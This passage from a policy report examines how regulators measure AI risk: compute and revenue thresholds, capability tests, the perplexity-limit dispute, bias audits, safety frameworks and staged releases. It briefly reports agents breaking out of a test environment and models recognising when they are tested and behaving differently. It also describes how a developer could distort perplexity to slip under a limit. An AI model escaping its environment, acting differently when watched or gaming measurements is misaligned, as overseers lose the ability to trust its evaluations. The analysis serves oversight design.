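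Incident reports can reveal a problem even when their count is useless as a measure. One report of agents breaking out of a test environment shows that this can happen, whatever the rate, and collisions with gates pointed Waymo to a fault it could fix. To find such problems, a regulator needs detailed descriptions and a low reporting threshold more than complete numbers. California instead has a high threshold and asks for a short statement, so it may receive very few reports and learn little from each.

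## Compute thresholds, audits and risk assessments

Regulators can also measure an AI system, or the firm behind it, before anything goes wrong. This avoids the main weakness of incident reports, since a company knows how many operations it used to train a model whether or not anyone has noticed harm. But legislators have to assume that a bigger model, a higher test score or a missing document means harm is more likely, and the evidence for this is much better for some measures than for others.

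### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. For a language model of the usual design, a good estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

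The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, so Llama 3.1 exceeds only the European one. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach the European threshold in about a month and the states' threshold in about nine and a half months.

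The European threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its large model is harmless, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the list based on its test results or number of business users. The American threshold is fixed, although California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

Compute is a practical measure for regulators because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and an inspector can check its bills for chips and electricity. Models trained with more compute also tend to be better at a wide range of tasks, including some dangerous ones. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler concluded in 2024 that compute was the most suitable way to identify models for closer scrutiny, but that regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.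 Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too quickly, to support a threshold.

The relationship between training compute and capability changes partly because training methods improve. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model five months after Llama 3.1. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of Llama's total and well below the European threshold, yet V3 did as well or better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better software had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that needs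 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

More models cross a fixed compute threshold each year as companies buy more chips. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations by June 2025, about two years after GPT-4 became the first. Meanwhile, models as capable as the ones that originally worried legislators can stay below the threshold.

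Reasoning at run time weakens the link further. Since late 2024 companies have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering, and nobody counts those operations towards the threshold. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares the gains from this extra reasoning with those from reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Using OpenAI's benchmark data, Ord found that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much compute at run time. He expects most future gains from RL to come from longer reasoning. If he is right, someone could make a model far more capable by paying for more reasoning per question, without changing which side of the legal threshold it falls on.

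Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of benchmark results grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before. But long reasoning costs money for every question, which limits how much of it a lone criminal can afford, so training compute is probably still a better guide to small-scale misuse than to what a rich company or government can do.

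Regulators can learn almost nothing from a model's training compute about whether using it will erode people's skills. Both AI tutors in the Turkish school experiment used GPT-4, so their training compute was the same, but only the ordinary chatbot lowered students' exam scores.

### Revenue tests

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators use revenue as a proxy for a firm's ability to pay for compliance and as a way to spare universities and small companies, but it isn't directly related to how dangerous a model is.

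Some well-funded developers have almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without a product on sale. If a company like that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model in California, it would have to report critical incidents and publish basic information at release, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. California also bases its revenue test on the previous calendar year, so a developer whose sales first pass $500 million during 2027 takes on the extra duties in 2028.

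The number of users would track diffuse harm better than compute or revenue. The chatbot in the earlier example misled half a million of its 100 million users. With a million users, it would mislead only 5,000. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach, and the Digital Services Act bases its threshold on monthly users. The American laws on frontier models don't count users.

### Capability tests as triggers

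A more direct approach is to test what a model can do and require stronger safeguards once it passes a set level. Anthropic adopted such a policy in 2023, and by the end of 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, most of them built around such levels. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice now require the largest developers to write down their levels, though the companies choose both the levels and the tests.

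If a model can't answer textbook questions about a virus, it can't guide someone through the much harder work of making one. A clear failure on such a test is therefore strong evidence that the model is safe. A pass leaves the question open, because a model that answers every question may still be of little use in a laboratory, as the beginners in the eight-week trial found.

By 2025 the leading models no longer clearly failed tests of dangerous capabilities. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards were triggered without anyone having to prove harm, but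 this depended on the company choosing to be cautious about an ambiguous result.

Small tests can also give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a company must add safeguards if its model solves at least 50 of 100 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50, in which case the company would not have to add them. With 1,000 tasks and a threshold of 500, the chance is below 0.1%.

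Writing a thousand hard tasks is expensive, however, and gets more expensive as models improve. The evaluators at METR measure a model by the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Timing one skilled person on each of 100 tasks of that length would take about 2,700 hours. At that rate of improvement, a company that tested its models every six months would find them completing tasks about three times as long at each test. If it set a trigger at four times today's level, a new model could reach it in about seven months.

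### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that does not depend on a list of tasks. It is based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. Perplexity is the fourth root of 256, because there are four tokens, so it equals 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.8. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which for N tokens is

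log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

The first model scores 1.39 and the second 1.04. AI developers also call this number the loss, and they try to minimize it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for using log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) a very large body of text. If so, the score should track general ability even when nobody knows which new skills will appear. OpenAI's published scores are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If these are natural logarithms,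 perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.80 to 0.70 takes less than eight months at the faster rate, compared with four and a half years at the slower one.

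OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure on 30 November. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures behind these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

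Kaplan first objects that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph the same way. The graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come after pretraining.

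A rough estimate of how much a cap on perplexity could slow AI progress comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. The paper separates the effects of perplexity and release date on the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%) as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

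The second objection is that companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a company trains its model to give one token in every 100 a probability of one in a million instead of one half. This adds ln(500,000)/100 ≈ 0.13 to the log-perplexity, so a model that should score 0.70 scores 0.83 and appears to be behind OpenAI's current models.

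Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and by training the model briefly to recover hidden abilities. They are less sure about changes that would alter the score without any intent to cheat, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would turn to RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that behave in ways nobody intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

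Scores are also hard to compare across companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. According to *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, changing the size of the vocabulary is enough to lower perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit on the per-token score. Suppose one company divides 100 words into 130 tokens with a loss of 0.8 each, and another divides them into 180 tokens with a loss of 0.6 each. The second looks better per token, but its total loss is 108, against 104 for the first. Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this problem, provided everyone uses the same text.

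The choice of text mattered less than critics feared. OpenAI measured its scores on its own computer code, and Ord suggested that the sudden improvement might reflect heavier training on code. Ivanov got nearly the same result with web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, although he tested different models from OpenAI's.

Larsen and his co-authors still favour a perplexity limit as one part of a larger agreement. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them up, so that models would improve very quickly once someone lifted or broke the limit. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic already reports how much of its AI research AI performs, how well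 it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also argues that AI's share of research and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

Perplexity seems a reasonable way to follow one company's progress in pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit unless someone checks how the company measured it. It can't help with diffuse harms because companies measure it before the stage of training in which a model learns to please its users. A chatbot that flatters people and one that challenges them can therefore have the same score.

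### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is a test of requiring firms to measure a harm and publish the result. It forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

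The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants (30%) and 105 of 500 Black applicants (21%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 21/30 = 0.70. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of possible discrimination. If a tool gives scores rather than decisions, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

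The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied, though an applicant could use the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

The ratio directly measures unequal selection, but not whether the selection was right. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. If 30% of the white applicants and 21% of the Black applicants in the example were qualified, a tool that picked exactly the qualified people would have a ratio of 0.70. Whether that is fair depends partly on why the groups differ and on who decided what "qualified" means. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which a tool can't satisfy at once.

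Small groups produce unstable ratios. If five of 25 Native American applicants advance, their selection rate is 20% and their ratio is 0.67. If two more advanced, the ratio would rise to 0.93. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does.

Few employers have published the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that decides it is outside the law doesn't have to tell anyone, so applicants and regulators can't distinguish it from one that is ignoring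 the law. An employer with a poor impact ratio also has an incentive to decide that its tool plays only a minor part.

The city enforced the law mainly by waiting for complaints. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that the responsible city agency had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's hotline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32.

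Rejected job applicants rarely know that software assessed them, let alone how it treated other people. A lender, by contrast, must write to everyone it refuses and give its reasons. Local Law 144 made the harm measurable but not visible to the people who might complain, and nobody has shown whether the law reduced discrimination. The few published audits can't settle that, because the employers that published them are unlikely to be typical.

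### Audits of AI developers

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. A similar outside review of Anthropic suggests that auditors may have less trouble getting evidence than getting permission to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

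That is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Still, readers have to take the conclusions on trust. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reviewer might have reached a different view. Financial auditors face the same conflict between confidentiality and openness, and the usual solution is to let a government inspector see the auditor's working papers. Mandatory AI audits could work the same way.

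### Written safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out the dangers a developer will look for, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, follow it, review it at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The EU's code of practice asks signatories for a similar framework and for a report on each of their most capable models. Signatories send both to the Commission's AI Office rather than the public. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

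A framework serves as a proxy for how much care a company takes. The reasoning is that a company that has to write down its plans will think of more dangers, and that outsiders can hold it to what it wrote. Researchers could check whether similar planning rules reduced pollution and food poisoning, but these frameworks concern catastrophes, which are too rare for researchers to compare how often they happen at companies with good and bad plans.

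Outsiders can grade the documents. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter limits on AI, had experts grade leading developers twice in 2025. No company received more than a D for its planning against existential risk (human extinction or a similar disaster). The grades are opinions from an organisation with a position in the debate, but they show that a company's framework can be far from convincing.

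Under California's SB 53, a company breaks the law if it fails to do what its own framework promises, so a violation can't show how safe the company is compared with a competitor that promised less. Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to hold back more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while its competitors carried on. SB 53 would require a company to publish and justify such a change, but not to reverse it.

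### Impact assessments

Organisations that use AI usually write the impact assessments, while developers write the frameworks. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some of these organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify the authorities.

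Colorado's AI Act of 2024 imposed a broader duty, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it.

Neither the European nor the Colorado duty has ever applied, so neither has produced any results. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and Article 27 now starts in December 2027. Colorado first moved its start date from February to June 2026. Before then, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that relies on telling people about automated decisions and explaining them, and dropped the compulsory impact assessments. Businesses had argued that the duties were vague and expensive. Supporters could not point to any evidence that such assessments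 reduce discrimination, though a few years under the law might have produced some.

A risk assessment of an agent, an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, may be accurate when an organisation starts to use the agent but out of date a year later. Reed and colleagues cite research on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it interacts with people and other systems. An agent can also recruit other agents that its user has never examined. Regular monitoring would help, but it has to measure the agent's actual behaviour, which raises the same problems as counting incidents.

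Impact assessments could cover diffuse and delayed harms, since the person writing one can consider anything, but the laws did not require it. A hospital that assessed a scan-reading system under the European or Colorado rules would have to consider whether the software treats some patients worse than others, but not whether the hospital's radiologists will still be able to read scans without the software.

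### The proxies compared

| Proxy | Harm it is meant to track | Strength of the link | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Moderate among models of the same date; weakens as training methods improve and reasoning moves to run time | Over 30 models passed the European line by mid-2025, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed below it and matched Llama 3.1 |
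| Revenue above $500 million | None directly; it spares small firms | None to danger, loose to number of users | Exempts well-funded developers without sales from publishing a framework |
| Capability tests | Misuse, loss of control | Strong when a model clearly fails, weak when it passes | Anthropic tightened safeguards in 2025 without proof of harm |
| Perplexity | Dangerous general ability | Good for pretraining within one company; misses later training | No limit agreed; one based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3 |
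| Impact ratio in bias audits | Discrimination in hiring | Direct for unequal selection, none for accuracy | 18 of 391 employers had published an audit; auditors found 17 potential violations where the city found one |
| Safety frameworks | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Untested, because the harm is too rare to count | Twelve companies had published policies by the end of 2025; no developer that the Future of Life Institute assessed got above a D for planning against existential risk |
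| Impact assessments | Discrimination and violations of rights | Plausible from other industries, unmeasured for AI | European duty postponed to December 2027; Colorado's dropped before it began |

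## How measures fail under enforcement, and how to design better ones

Researchers usually show that a proxy tracks a harm when nobody gains by changing the number. Once a fine depends on the number, a firm can avoid the fine by reducing the harm or by moving the number some other way, and it will tend to choose whichever is cheaper. In the 1990s Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to their results on a new state test. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron of RAND compared those results with scores on a federal test that carried no rewards, and found that maths scores had risen roughly four times as much on the state test. Pupils had probably learned something, but most of the gain was specific to the state test.

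### Four pitfalls of performance standards

Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, names four ways performance standards go wrong in practice: conflict, fraud and gaming, "teaching to the test", and tunnel vision.

Environmental groups and businesses have both sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its emissions standards, although supporters of flexible rules expect them to cause less conflict. A limit on chatbot errors would probably cause more litigation, because companies would dispute the measure as well as the limit. In the audits of chatbots described earlier, the failure rate ranged from 20% to 90% depending on what counted as a failure.

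Volkswagen is the best-known case of fraud. Its diesel cars carried software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls in full only during the test. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the cars emitted more than 40 times the legal limit on the road. The deception lasted nearly seven years and led to a $14.7 billion judgment. University researchers exposed it by measuring the cars' emissions with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

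The EPA had already dealt with this kind of cheating in 1998, when it sued the leading makers of truck engines, which had programmed their engines to meet the limits at the speeds used in the test and to pollute more on long journeys. Coglianese and Nash estimate that the engines emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers paid $83 million, or about $20,000 per estimated death, although the settlement also obliged them to spend far more on cleaner engines. AI models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model's measured behaviour may differ from its behaviour in use even if nobody intended to cheat, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* warns in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

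A firm can meet a standard in the way that costs it least without breaking any rule, though this may do little for the standard's purpose. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a generative AI service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The developer assembles the question banks itself, with at least 500 questions of each type. A company could pass by writing easy questions or by training its model on questions like those in the test. Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the quality of the services is unknown.

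Tunnel vision means setting a standard for one goal and forgetting the others. American regulators required medicines to come in containers that children could not open. Many adults struggled to open them too, so they left aspirin bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to write a standard that covered adults as well. They repeated the mistake with air bags, which they first tested on dummies the size of an average man. The bags endangered children and smaller adults. The Chinese standard avoids this mistake by also limiting needless refusals. A rule that counted only false answers would favour a chatbot that declined every difficult question.

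Coglianese argues in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance standards can still work, but only when regulators can be sure how firms are performing.

### Effort moves to what regulators measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a penalty can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. In its economic model, an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties. The main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who therefore spends more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

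An AI company can face the same choice. Suppose it has ten safety engineers. Some of them reduce false answers, which auditors can count, and the rest redesign the product so that users keep their own skills, which nobody measures. With t engineers on either problem, the company prevents $10√t million of harm from that problem, so each extra engineer prevents less than the one before.

| | Engineers on false answers | Engineers on lost skills | Harm prevented |
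|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5 | 5 | $44.7 million |
| Penalty for false answers | 10 | 0 | $31.6 million |
| Heavier penalty, five more engineers | 15 | 0 | $38.7 million |
| Heavier still, ten more engineers | 20 | 0 | $44.7 million |

The penalty has to double the size of the safety team just to leave the public as well off as it was with no penalty. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the stronger result that the best reward for the measured task is zero when the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured one. They use this to explain why home improvement contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays make homeowners miserable. A bonus would make the builder hurry, and the contract can't specify courtesy or attention to detail.

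The result depends on the worker doing some of the unmeasured task without extra pay. If the company in the example would employ no safety engineers unless a law made it, a penalty for false answers raises the harm prevented from nothing to about $31.6 million, and the public gains. AI companies seem to fall somewhere between these two cases. Anthropic published its study of programmers' lost skills, which it had no legal duty to run, and a narrow penalty might crowd out that sort of voluntary work.

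Holmstrom and Milgrom also show ways around the problem. If work on the measured task makes the other task easier, rewarding the measured task helps both. An employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and a government could make a health or education agency responsible for addressing lost skills while a different agency enforces the error limit. When employers can't measure performance, they often restrict what employees may do. A regulator could similarly combine an outcome-based rule for false answers with a process rule for lost skills, such as requiring AI tutors to offer hints before solutions.

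### Why a firm may prefer not to know

A measure also fails if the firm avoids collecting it. Reed and colleagues point out that better monitoring gives a firm's opponents better evidence against it, whereas a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. The EU's AI Act adds to the incentive not to monitor. Organisations that use high-risk systems must suspend a system when they have reason to think it poses a risk, and they will seldom have such a reason if they don't monitor it. Reed and colleagues regard this duty to suspend as absolute.

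Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a feature harms its users. A $2 million study would settle the question, and if the feature is harmful the company must withdraw it and lose $50 million in profit. Without the study, a harmful feature has a 5% chance of being exposed by somebody else, which would cost the company $100 million. The expected costs are

with the study: 2 + (0.3 × 50) = $17 million

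without the study: 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = $1.5 million.

The study would pay for itself only if the cost of exposure exceeded about $1.1 billion. A $16 million fine for failing to run the study would create the same incentive, and an inspector could impose it without proving any harm. Another remedy is to make the firm prove that it complies. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists the burden of proof among the features that make one performance standard work differently from another.

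### Staged release with a comparison group

Regulators could require a company to withhold a new feature from a randomly chosen group of users. That group would provide a baseline for measuring which effects the feature caused.

The Gambia used a similar design for an outcome that takes decades to appear. Starting in 1986, it introduced hepatitis B vaccination for infants area by area, in random order, over about four years. This let researchers follow roughly 120,000 children, about half of them vaccinated, and compare how many developed liver cancer as adults.

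Here is what the design could detect for a chatbot. Suppose a company with 20 million users adds a feature that drafts people's messages, plans and arguments before they ask. It withholds the feature from 200,000 random users for two years. It then invites them, and 200,000 random users who were offered the feature, to take a short reasoning test without AI and answer questions about their beliefs and health. A quarter of them reply, which gives 50,000 people in each group. By the sample-size formula used for colonoscopies, the study has an 80% chance of detecting effects of the following size:

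| Outcome | Level without the feature | Smallest detectable effect | Smallest detectable effect with contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the reasoning test | Average | 0.018 standard deviations | 0.044 standard deviations |
| Belief in a particular false claim | 50% | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| New cases of depression in a year | 10 per 1,000 | 1.8 per 1,000 | 4.4 per 1,000 |

Contamination occurs when people in the comparison group get the tool anyway. The last column assumes that 40% of the group without the feature use a rival's version, and 20% of those offered the feature never use it. The groups then differ in use by only 40 percentage points, so the study measures 40% of the true effect.

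Without contamination, the study would almost certainly detect the harm from the app in the earlier example, which raised depression from 10 to 13 cases per 1,000. With contamination, it would have slightly less than an even chance. The company could restore the 80% chance of detection by collecting about 115,000 replies in each group, which means inviting about 920,000 people, or 4.6% of its users. The study would still miss the effect of a chatbot that moved belief in a false claim from 50% to 50.5%.

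The design has other weaknesses. People who reply may differ from those who don't. For example, any users the feature makes withdrawn may be less likely to reply. The company also controls what the comparison group receives, so it could make the new version look better by neglecting the old one. A regulator would need to set the comparison product, outcomes and dates in writing before the release.

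Random selection of individuals doesn't work when people share a tool or its effects, as pupils in one classroom do. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) explains that researchers must then randomise whole schools or hospitals, which may be impossible if the partner organisation has only one. Doing so also takes many more people, because pupils at one school resemble one another. The sample grows by a factor of

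1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pupils tested in each school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 100 pupils per school and ρ = 0.15, the factor is about 16. The test of a maths tutor described earlier, which needed 1,570 students per group, would need about 25,000, or 250 schools in each group.

### Baselines recorded before deployment

If a tool will reach everyone at the same time, a regulator can at least record how people perform before it arrives. European law already requires a similar baseline for industrial sites. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, the operator of a plant that handles hazardous substances must report the state of the soil and groundwater before the plant opens. When the plant closes, the operator must clean up any significant pollution it has added. The regulator can therefore hold the operator responsible for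 that pollution without establishing who caused any earlier pollution.

Soil mostly stays the same unless someone pollutes it, but people's skills change for many reasons. A baseline taken in 2026 can show how much doctors' skills have changed by 2031, but not how much of the change is due to AI, which was the main weakness of the Polish colonoscopy study. Baselines help most when different places adopt a tool at different times, because the late adopters can then serve as a comparison.

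Developers can collect a richer baseline by running a tool in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions that nobody acts on. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for identifying people at risk of homelessness. In September 2022 it produced a list of 100 people, while officials kept distributing rental assistance as usual. Over the next year 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and the list overlapped little with the people the existing process was helping. A hospital could do the same with scan-reading software for three months. It would learn how many growths its doctors find alone and how many both the doctors and the software miss. The earlier arithmetic had to assume these numbers. The method raises an ethical problem, since some of those 22 people might have kept their homes if officials had acted on the list.

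### Testing people without the tool

Regular tests of unaided performance would reveal lost skill directly, and pilots and British mammogram readers already take them. But attaching penalties to the results can lead to cheating. Some teachers cheated once their own or their schools' standing depended on students' test results. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators had tampered with results in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

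The federal test that exposed Kentucky's inflated scores suggests a better design. Nobody gains much by preparing for it, because it goes to a random sample of pupils, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and it produces no scores for individual pupils and usually none for schools. A medical regulator could similarly test a few randomly chosen doctors at each hospital on new cases every year and publish only averages.

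Averages for each hospital would show which hospitals are losing skill, but a government that wanted to charge the developer would need to group the results by product. If doctors' unaided scores fell at 40 hospitals that use one company's software and held steady at 40 that use another's, the first company's software would be a plausible cause. But the hospitals chose their software, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Testing would also take doctors away from patients.

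### Protected reporting

The aviation system described earlier attracts reports of near misses by waiving penalties for the people who send them. The EPA adopted a similar policy for companies in 2000. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The company still has to give up any money it saved by breaking the rule.

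A waiver helps only if the penalty is what deters the company from looking. In the $2 million study example, most of the expected cost came from having to withdraw a profitable feature, which a waiver doesn't change. If the regulator let the company repair the feature for $5 million and keep it on sale, the expected cost of looking would fall from $17 million to $3.5 million. That is still more than the $1.5 million cost of staying ignorant, so even with such generous protection, the regulator would have to require the company to measure.

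Employees may be willing to report problems that their company would rather not investigate. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who disclose catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. It would not protect an engineer who reported that a product was slowly making students worse at maths. The main flaw of protected reporting, as with other reporting systems, is that most events go unreported.

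### Independent verification of harm data

Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Standard definitions would let a regulator compare companies, and verification would make it harder for companies to understate their figures. Someone would also have to collect data on how much people use each product. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, regards the lack of this data as a threat to all the new incident-reporting laws.

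Verification works only if the verifier has a reason to be honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) changed the system for about half of 473 factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and having other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

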